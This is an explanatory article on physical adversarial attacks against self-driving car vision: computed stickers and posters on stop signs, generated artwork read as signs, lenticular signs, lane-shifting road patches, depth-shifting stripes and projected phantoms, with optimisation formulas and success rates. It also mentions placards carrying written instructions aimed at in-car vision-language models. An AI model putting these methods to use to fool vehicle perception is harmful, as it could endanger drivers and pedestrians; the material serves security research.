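# Adversarial attacks on self-driving cars: altered signs, projected images and adversarial clothing

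## How a self-driving car sees signs, lanes and people, and how it can be misled

A physical adversarial attack changes real objects or lighting to make an AI model misread what its camera sees. The change, which researchers call a perturbation, might be a sticker on a stop sign, a patch of projected light or a pattern on a T-shirt. Self-driving cars are an obvious target because their software steers and brakes partly based on camera images, and anyone at the roadside can alter what a camera sees without touching the car. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the cameras and other sensors of such cars. Most used recorded data or simulators, and only some tested attacks in the physical world.

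### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The term "self-driving car" is used both for cars that a driver must supervise and for cars that need no driver. The standard scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation under all conditions). At level 2, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver monitors it and stays fully responsible. At level 3, the system drives, but a driver must take over on request. At level 4, the system drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver.

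The effect of an attack depends on whether someone in the car can overrule the software. Driver assistance is automation that a human driver must supervise, and NHTSA tells US consumers that even the most automated cars they can buy need their undivided attention. If the software misses a stop sign, the driver may still brake. In a driverless car, such as a robotaxi, other sensors, a stored map or a software check has to catch the mistake.

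Robotaxis usually carry more of that equipment. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars on the current robotaxi from Waymo, Google's sister company. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and so records shape and depth. For Tesla, the paper lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar. The two companies disagree about whether cameras alone are enough for full autonomy. Waymo, which is not a neutral party, found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

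### One stop sign, frame by frame

As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its camera sends images to an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. For each object it detects, the network outputs a box around that region of the image, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Software then discards detections that score below a set threshold. Some systems also use a separate classifier to decide which sign is in the box. Because low-scoring detections are discarded, an attacker can make the system miss a stop sign by pushing its score below the threshold, even if the detector never labels it as something else.

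Detection is unreliable at long range even without an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the video through four detectors. One of them, YOLO v5, found the unaltered sign in about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, half at 30 to 35, 89% at 25 to 30 and every frame within 20 metres.

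Since single frames are unreliable, the next stage links detections over time. A tracker uses the box's estimated motion to predict where it should appear in the next image, then corrects the estimate when the new detection arrives. It starts a track only after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended values of 6 and 60 frames for a camera running at 30 frames a second, so the car keeps tracking a sign for two seconds after the detector loses it. Wang and colleagues cite much shorter deletion settings for other systems, with 6 missed frames for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and 5 for Autoware.AI.

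Some production cars keep a sign in memory for even longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models and found that three remembered a detected sign until the car had passed the sign's position. They called this spatial memorisation.

The car then combines the camera's findings with those of its other sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar supplies three-dimensional shape, radar supplies speed, and cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. In late fusion, software detects objects separately in each sensor's data, then pairs a lidar box with a camera box if the two overlap enough. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects. Gupta and Passerone point out that late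 fusion leaves separate detections to compare, whereas in early fusion a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the merged data. With a stop sign, lidar can confirm that there is a plate on a post, but the car still depends on the cameras to read the plate.

A car can also get information about signs from a map. Waymo uses its detailed maps as one more input, a kind of memory, which frees computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. Tesla's driver assistance relies on maps far less. According to the owner's manual, its *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* feature, which works with cruise control and automated steering, relies heavily on the cameras because even the latest map data omit some stop signs.

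In the last stage, the planner uses the distance to a stop sign to set a speed for each moment up to the stop line, and the controller converts those speeds into braking. The cycle repeats with the next image. Wang and colleagues put the minimum braking distance at about 15 metres from 30 mph and about 20 metres from 35 mph, assuming hard braking of about 6 metres per second squared. A car at 30 mph goes from 35 metres to 15 metres from the stop line in a second and a half, or about 45 frames, and whether it stops in time depends mostly on what happens in that stretch. At the gentler 3.4 metres per second squared that Wang and colleagues also tested, the car would need about 26 metres to stop, so it would have to register the sign earlier.

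The Tesla feature shows the driver a red line on the display that marks where the car will stop. If no line appears, the car does not slow down. The manual also warns that the feature may detect a stop sign or traffic light incorrectly and brake unexpectedly.

The car processes people in much the same stages as signs, but it also has to predict where they will walk. Lane detection differs more, because it locates lines on the road surface that the car continuously steers by. A small sideways error in those lines can therefore move the car, even if it hasn't missed an object or detected one that isn't there.

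Newer systems merge several of these steps. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into driving decisions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that proposes a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Much less is known about how a camera error spreads through such systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traced sensor attacks from the first error to the physical consequence across 121 papers, but did not cover end-to-end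 driving.

### From digital images to real objects

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and found that many also misled networks that had not been used to make them.

That work concerned digital files, where the attacker controls every pixel of one fixed image. On a road, the attacker places an object in the world, and the camera takes a new picture of it thirty times a second. Halving the distance to a sign doubles its width in the image. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the stop sign grew from 30 pixels to 416 over the range at which the detector could find it, and most of the fine detail that can affect the detector at 416 pixels is lost at 30. The viewing angle also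 changes as the car drives past the sign beside the lane. Sun and shadow alter the colours, and motion and focus blur the edges.

The attacker also controls only a small part of the picture, perhaps the face of the sign or the front of a shirt, and cannot control the background, the camera or the car's speed. A perturbation too faint for people to notice will often be too faint to show up after printing and re-photographing, which is why so many physical perturbations are plainly visible.

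Early attacks lost much of their effect when moved from digital images to the physical world. Jia and colleagues describe one set of adversarial examples that worked across a sequence of digital images but failed in most of the same sequence in the physical world. Another team's stickers fooled a detector, but only indoors and at short range. By 2019 the best road test had reached a 72% success rate against a detector in a car driving at a constant 30 km/h. Designers achieved this largely by optimising each pattern for many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions at once.

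### Types of attack, and what counts as success

A hiding attack stops the system from detecting something that is there, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, so the car drives on. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there, so the car brakes for a stop sign that is only a pattern on a poster. In a misclassification attack, the system detects the object but misidentifies it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80.

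The categories overlap in practice, since a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign has also missed the stop sign. Attacks on lane detection don't fit well into any of the three, and Khan and colleagues treat them as a separate goal.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its internal parameters. For example, a researcher running YOLO v5 on a laptop can calculate which change to each pixel would lower the stop-sign score fastest. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Attacks on production cars are usually black-box because manufacturers keep their software closed. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

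To attack a closed system, an attacker usually designs the perturbation on a surrogate, a public model that does a similar job, and then tries it on the real target. If the perturbation still works there, it is said to transfer. Transfer is unreliable. Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on production cars lists the transfer rates originally reported for three well-known sign attacks, which range from 18.9% to 89.8%.

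Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. Such a rate means little without definitions of a trial and a success. In the 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues reproduced RP2, a much-cited sticker attack from 2018, and measured how often the older detector YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign. The success rate averaged 71.2% over all distances from 4 to 45 metres. But YOLO v2 could not find an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Its miss rate for the plain sign, averaged from their figures in the same way, was about 66%, so the stickers added roughly five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

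That 71.2% is a model-level result, which describes the output of one AI model. A system-level result describes what the whole car does or tells its driver. When Wang and colleagues fed the same detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, the car did not cross the stop line at 25 mph in any of ten runs. Similarly, an appearing attack succeeds at model level if the detector reports a stop sign on a T-shirt for three frames, but it succeeds at system level only if the car slows down or displays the sign.

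### What an attacker can alter

Cameras are the easiest sensors to attack. In Gupta and Passerone's comparison, an attacker needs only a line of sight and a printed patch to mislead a camera, but needs a calibrated laser to interfere with lidar.

Signs are the most studied surface, and attackers can put stickers on them or cover them with a printed poster. Attackers can also alter the road. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites patches that look like road stains and can shift the lane lines a car detects, and Gupta and Passerone describe printed road posters that make a detector report obstacles where there are none. Other attacks use light, which leaves no lasting mark. Attackers have projected textures onto signs, and have used flickering LEDs to add stripes that people at the scene cannot see to the camera's image.

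Adversarial patterns printed on clothing move with the wearer, and some keep a detector from finding that person. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) instead hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians.

Written text became a way to attack self-driving cars once they began to carry vision-language models. These models can read the words on a placard, so an attacker can try writing an instruction to the car on one.

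## Altered signs and road surfaces: how a printed pattern is computed and how well it works

Researchers usually use software to compute an attack pattern against a model whose parameters they know, typically a public one. They then print the pattern and test it in front of a camera. Most of the altered signs described here come from variations on a single method from 2017.

### Computing the pattern

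To design a sticker meant to make a detector miss a stop sign, a researcher collects photographs of stop signs and marks the area on each sign that the sticker will cover. Software pastes an arbitrary starting pattern into that area, then randomly changes the sign's size and tilt and the brightness of the scene. It runs the pictures through the detector and turns the output into a single number, the loss, which is low when the attack works. The loss could simply be the detector's confidence that the picture contains a stop sign.

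With the model's parameters, the software can also calculate how the loss would change if each pixel of the pattern became slightly lighter or darker. It then adjusts all the pixels a little to lower the loss, draws new random variations, and repeats the process. A pattern may take hundreds or thousands of rounds.

The random variation is what made physical attacks workable. Earlier methods tuned a pattern to one fixed picture, and the effect often vanished when the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their remedy expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image $x'$ that solves

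$$\max_{x'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. A transformation $t$ is a random change of view, such as a particular tilt, distance and brightness, drawn from the range $T$. $P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, $y^{*}$, for the altered image under that view, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over views drawn from $T$. In the second term, $d$ measures how different the altered image looks from the original under the same view, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. The software can't average over every possible view, so it estimates the average from a fresh random sample at each step.

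Athalye and colleagues tested the method on two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from varied viewpoints. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. They also found that the wider the range of views a pattern has to work from, the more visible the change generally has to be. This is a problem for anyone altering a road sign, because a car sees the sign over a very wide range of distances.

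### A toy example with two views

Suppose that a pattern has only two ingredients, fine detail and coarse shapes. The attacker has one unit of ink to divide between them, an amount $a$ for fine detail and an amount $b$ for coarse shapes. The detector reports a stop sign when its score is 0.5 or more, and the score depends on the view:

- Near: $0.9 - 0.8a - 0.5b$
- Far: $0.8 - 0.1a - 0.5b$

Fine detail is very effective up close, but most of it is lost at a distance.

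If the software optimises for the near view alone, it uses all the ink for fine detail, because a unit of ink lowers the near score by 0.8 when used for fine detail and by only 0.5 when used for coarse shapes. The near score drops to 0.1, but the far score is still 0.7, so the detector finds the sign as the car approaches.

If the software now minimises the average of the two scores, $0.85 - 0.45a - 0.5b$, it puts all the ink into coarse shapes because they lower the average faster. The scores become 0.4 near and 0.3 far, and the detector misses the sign in both views. The real formula averages logarithms of probabilities, but the principle is the same.

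The attacker has accepted a weaker attack in the near view, where the score was 0.1 before, to make the attack work from far away too. A low average score doesn't guarantee success in every view. The fine-detail pattern averages 0.4, which is below the threshold, but the detector still finds that sign from far away.

### Printing and disguise

A pattern also has to survive the printer, and on a public road it shouldn't look like an attack. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built both requirements into a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

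$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^{V}}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + A_i(M\cdot\delta)),\; y^{*}\big)$$

The last term pushes the model's output toward the attacker's label $y^{*}$. The model is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $J$ measures how far its output is from $y^{*}$. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign drawn from $X^{V}$, a collection of real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, together with artificially varied copies. $M$ is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the perturbation to the stickers. $A_i$ tilts and scales the stickers to match the sign in picture $i$. In the first term, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the perturbation's overall size, and $\lambda$ is again a weight.

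NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert\hat p-p'\rvert$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies the differences between $\hat p$ and every printable colour $p'$, so an exact match with any of them gives zero. If the printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), mid-grey scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 scores 0.09, and white scores 0.

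The mask, which set the stickers' position and shape, provided most of the disguise. Eykholt and colleagues first had the software perturb the whole sign to find the regions that most affected the model. They then placed the stickers over those regions and shaped them like graffiti or abstract art, because drivers are used to vandalised signs and tend to ignore the marks.

### The 2017 stop sign

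The best-known result of this method is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers that a classifier read as "Speed Limit 45". Eykholt and colleagues trained the classifier themselves on 17 kinds of US road sign, and it labeled 91% of ordinary test images correctly. They tested two sticker designs, photographing each from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier read the sign with art-style stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases, and the sign with graffiti-style stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in 10. It still read the graffiti-style sign as a stop sign in four of the other five.

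Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier assigned a confidence of 0.37 to "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 to "Stop".

For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They ran every tenth frame through the classifier. The art stickers produced the wrong label in 84.8% of the frames tested, and a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign did so in 100%. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, classified a sign with a different set of art stickers as "Speed Limit 80" in 87.5% of frames.

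In these tests, the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and gave the classifier a small image containing little else, so no software had to find the sign. The car only carried the camera, and no driving software acted on the classifier's output.

### The dispute over detectors

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois had already questioned whether such attacks would matter on the road. They argued that a pattern which fools a model at one distance will usually fail at others, so a car that takes a majority vote over many frames will still identify the sign correctly. They printed perturbed stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to mimic a full-size sign a few metres away. With one attack method, the detector YOLO found 29% of the perturbed signs and 65% of the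 plain ones at the shorter distance. At the longer distance the pattern made almost no difference, and YOLO found 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the plain ones.

They then attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made mistakes, the one notable exception being two frames in which it misclassified a sign as a sports ball.

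This was weak evidence that detectors are safe. The patterns came from older methods that don't average over views, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the plain signs too, so an attack could show little effect at that distance.

Their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), cast more doubt on the sticker result. They ran the RP2 team's own images and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

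Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping, because cutting a sign out neatly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and tilt, which a physical pattern has to withstand. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. It also uses the sign's surroundings and a more detailed picture of the sign than the classifier had. They said that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they didn't claim that detectors were immune.

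Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this objection by cropping the images at random instead of by hand. The art stickers still produced "Speed Limit 45" about 70% of the time, and a wrong answer of any kind about 90% of the time. Imprecise boxes alone therefore don't explain why the detectors resisted the attacks so well.

By the end of 2017, researchers on both sides had fooled a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed three stop-sign patterns that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into video. When printed, two worked only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, worked better, though the researchers noted that a tree behind the sign may have helped by reducing the contrast.

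The RP2 team addressed object detectors more fully in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). A classifier gives one answer per image, but the version of YOLO they attacked scores 1,805 possible boxes, and a hiding attack fails if even one of them scores highly enough for "stop sign". So they used the highest stop-sign score in any box as the loss and minimised it. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their first patterns had stopped working whenever the sign changed position in the image. They replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with one on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

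The patterns were computed using YOLO v2, and the same videos were then run through Faster R-CNN to test whether the patterns also worked against it. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (attacked directly) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
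| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Printed patterns can fool a detector. Both outdoor attacks on YOLO v2 would succeed under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, but both outdoor transfers to another detector would fail.

But each video began only 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, well inside the braking distance from 30 mph, so the test left out the stretch of road where a missed detection would matter most. In a 2017 blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that the detectors found the stickered sign only from 3 or 4 feet away, too late for a car to react. Wang and colleagues later reproduced the test starting 45 metres away, and found that the stickers caused few misses beyond those the detector ordinarily made. The 2018 experiment did not resolve Lu and colleagues' doubt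 about whether a car would get enough good frames in time.

### Patches along the edge, and stickers for any sign

Patterns strong enough to fool a detector tend to be conspicuous. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, used patterns that a person would probably notice, though they would still recognise the stop sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that it is hard to hide anything on road signs because their designs are plain and uniform.

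One newer approach leaves the middle of the sign alone. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the perturbation to a thin ring along the sign's edge, so that drivers could still read the number or arrow. They trained a second neural network to generate the ring, using a loss with separate terms for disguise:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{colour}} + g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}$$

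$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the model's score for the correct sign, averaged over random rotations, sizes and lighting. $L_{\text{colour}}$ is high when the ring contains extreme colours or doesn't match the colours around it, and $L_{\text{texture}}$ is high when the ring's texture doesn't match its surroundings. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. $\Delta E$ is the colour difference between the ring and the background, on a scale designed to match human perception. The function $g$ is close to 0 when $\Delta E$ is large and close to 1 when it is small, so the search matches the colours first and then refines the texture.

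Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90%, and printed versions kept working from various distances and angles. But the targets were classifiers, which receive an image of a sign that something else has already located, so the 2017 objection applies here too. The result doesn't show that a detector on a moving car would misread the sign.

Each pattern described so far was computed for a particular sign. A universal sticker is a single pattern intended to work on many signs. In principle the method changes little, since the software averages the loss over pictures of different signs as well as different views. As in Athalye and colleagues' work, a pattern generally has to be stronger and more visible the more situations it has to cover.

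Eykholt and colleagues tried something close to this in 2018, an appearing attack on YOLO v2 that used a sticker designed to work anywhere in a scene instead of on one object. With several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, the detector reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was never more than 10 feet away, and the results varied greatly with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The researchers had spent much less time on this attack than on the hiding attack and considered the results preliminary.

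### Logos and artwork that a model reads as a sign

An attacker can create a false traffic sign without altering a real one. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank round signs so that a classifier classified them as traffic signs. A classifier trained only on traffic signs gives a traffic-sign label to any image, including a logo. This normally does little harm because the software can discard labels that have low confidence or change from frame to frame. Optimising the alterations gives the wrong label high confidence and keeps it stable across frames.

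The researchers put printed signs on a pole and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. The test system searched each frame for circles and classified what was inside them. Blank signs with an added pattern produced the intended label in 96.5% of the frames in which the system found a sign, altered traffic signs in 92.8% and logos in 52.5%. With a second classifier, which the researchers hadn't used to compute the patterns, the best blank sign reached 97.7% and the best altered traffic sign 96.7%.

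These percentages are for the method's best examples, because the researchers printed only two signs of each kind, chosen from those that had done well in simulation. Only 18.7% of the patterned blank signs had worked in simulated physical conditions. An attacker could also select signs this way, since one good sign is enough, but would need a close copy of the target model to know which to choose. When the researchers tested the full set of blank signs on the second classifier, only 6% worked in the same simulation. The road figures also leave out frames in which the system found no sign.

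More recent attacks use image generators to make artwork that looks ordinary. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DiffSign, which uses a diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture that matches a text description. The description keeps some features of a real sign but replaces the ones people rely on most. In one example, a painted ghost replaces the word "STOP".

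The software runs the generated picture through a detector and crops it to the main object, so that it doesn't end up optimising something in the background. It then changes the starting noise and the generator's internal text input, instead of editing pixels directly, to lower the loss

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

$L_d$ measures how far the detector's confidence in the false sign falls short of the threshold for reporting it. $L_s$ uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how poorly the picture matches the ghost part of the description. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The second style of DiffSign starts from a photograph that the attacker supplies, which helps with signs that the image generator has learned little about, such as Chinese speed limits.

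Ma and colleagues printed the artwork as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector they had used to compute the patterns falsely reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. With patterns designed to be detected as a 5 km/h speed limit sign, it reported that sign in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

The false stop sign succeeded in 64% to 100% of frames on average when tested in sunshine and from straight ahead, on detectors that the method hadn't used. It did worst on YOLO v4, where the rate fell to 17% beyond 25 metres.

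DiffSign's advantage over older methods is largely that it transfers better to detectors it wasn't optimised against. In a digital comparison on eight detectors, an earlier attack that altered individual pixels succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the detector it was optimised against, but in 0.5% on YOLO v5. It averaged 17%, against 82.7% for DiffSign. An earlier image-generator attack that used the same description without a detector to guide it averaged 15.3%, so most of DiffSign's effect comes from the optimisation rather than the sign-like description. Transfer still varied with the test conditions. DETR, for example, detected the false stop sign in 99% of outdoor frames but in only 42% of the digital cases. Ma and colleagues also report a 97% success rate on the sign-reading systems of two production car brands.

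### Images that depend on the viewpoint

All of these methods search for a pattern that works from as many positions as possible. Sitawarin and colleagues took the opposite approach, using lenticular printing to show the camera one image and the driver another. This is the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when they are tilted. A sheet of narrow lenses covers two interleaved images, and the viewing angle determines which one is visible. A car's camera and its driver's eyes are at different heights, so in principle the driver could see a harmless sign while the camera records a speed limit.

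This needs no optimisation and no knowledge of the target model, because the camera receives a picture of a genuine sign. The researchers mounted three such signs indoors and photographed them from 1.9 metres away at three heights. One showed "Speed limit 60" or "No passing", depending on the viewing angle. Their system correctly read the image each sign showed at each height. They didn't test the signs from a moving car.

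An anamorphic image achieves something similar through geometry alone. It is a picture stretched so that it looks right from only one position, like the elongated letters painted on roads. An anamorphic stop sign could look like a sign to an approaching camera but like meaningless shapes to people on the pavement.

The narrow viewpoint disguises the image but also limits its effectiveness. If a tracker requires six consecutive detections at 30 frames a second, the image must keep its shape for a fifth of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost 3 metres. A lenticular sign would also have to show the camera the same image for that long, while the driver continued to see the other one.

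### Road surfaces

Lane-keeping software steers continuously by the lines it detects, so a pattern on the road only has to bend those detected lines slightly over many frames to make the car drift out of its lane.

A road patch is harder to optimise than a sign. The software can vary the views of a sign independently, but a road attack that works in one frame moves the car and so changes what the camera sees in the next. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), by Takami Sato and colleagues, handles this by including a model of the car's motion in the search. The patch resembled dirt on the road and was tested against openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on average, which is faster than a typical driver reacts. These results measure the whole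 system's steering errors, but the drives were simulated, and no car drove over a full-size patch on a public road.

In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on the ground at a junction, and a Tesla on Autopilot treated them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* likewise describes experiments in which Autopilot followed a fake lane into oncoming traffic. This evidence is unusually direct for a physical attack because it concerns the path of a production car, not just the output of one model.

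The 2019 result also comes from old software, from before Tesla switched to an end-to-end model. Such a model can use the other cars, the kerb and the general layout of the road when it chooses a path, so three stickers might influence it much less. They might also affect it in ways that nobody would predict from the older system. Finding out how a current Tesla responds would take a new test.

### Stripes that shift an obstacle's distance

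In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues in the United States and Japan reported an attack that needs no optimisation. In *Illusion of Depth*, they used plain repeating patterns to change the distance that a stereo camera measures.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, and a larger shift means a closer object. The distance is

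$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the lenses and $s$ the shift in pixels. Suppose that $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 12 centimetres. A car 12 metres ahead then produces a shift of 10 pixels.

If the back of that car carries identical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, the software may match a stripe in the left image with the neighbouring stripe in the right one. It would then place the car at 8 metres if it measured a shift of 15 pixels, or at 24 metres if it measured a shift of 5. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and found that an attacker can control the error quite precisely.

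The tests covered two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving software framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

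In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle instead of printing it, and part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An obstacle that seems farther away than it is could be more dangerous, because the car would brake late, but the 20-metre figure describes only what the camera measured, not how a car responded.

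Regularly spaced patterns like this are already common at the roadside, unlike computed stickers. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that ordinary objects, such as the bars of a fence, can cause the same errors without an attacker.

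## Projected images, shadows, infrared and pulsed light

Unlike a sticker, which affects every passing car until someone removes it, light can affect one car for half a second and leave no trace. Researchers have used light to project images of objects that aren't there, to change how a real sign or road surface looks, and to add things to a camera's image that people at the scene don't see. Most of these attacks work best in the dark because daylight can overwhelm the attacker's light.

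### Phantoms: pictures that a car treats as real objects

A phantom is a projected or displayed image that a car treats as a real object. It needs no optimisation because it is an ordinary picture of a pedestrian, a car or a sign. The detector correctly identifies what the picture shows, but the car mistakes the flat image for a solid object.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, based mainly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tested phantoms on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). One was the Autopilot of a Tesla Model X, first on HW 2.5 hardware and later on its successor, HW 3. The other was the Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera with a small display that can be added to ordinary cars. It warns the driver of hazards and shows the speed limit, but doesn't steer or brake.

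In the first experiments, the researchers projected human figures onto a road and signs onto trees and other surfaces. The projections worked at night, when they were visible, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article republished by Ben-Gurion University. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and detected a projected car as real. The Mobileye unit showed the driver a false speed limit. The phantoms also included lane lines, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The paper's abstract, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2020), lists steering into the oncoming lane among the effects.

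In the later experiments, reported in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into one corner of a McDonald's advertisement for nine consecutive frames, or 500 milliseconds. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard, and drove the Tesla towards it with Autopilot engaged. The car stopped in the middle of the road. This demonstration shows a system-level effect on a production car, but it gives no success rate, and the team did not try a full-size billboard beside a fast road.

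An image had to last 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye unit, according to the Wired article. A caption on Nassi and colleagues' project page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, probably by mistake, since that is the Mobileye figure. At 30 mph, a car travels about 5.6 metres in 0.42 seconds. A car that uses spatial memorisation, though, might still respond to a phantom object, such as a stop sign, after the image had disappeared.

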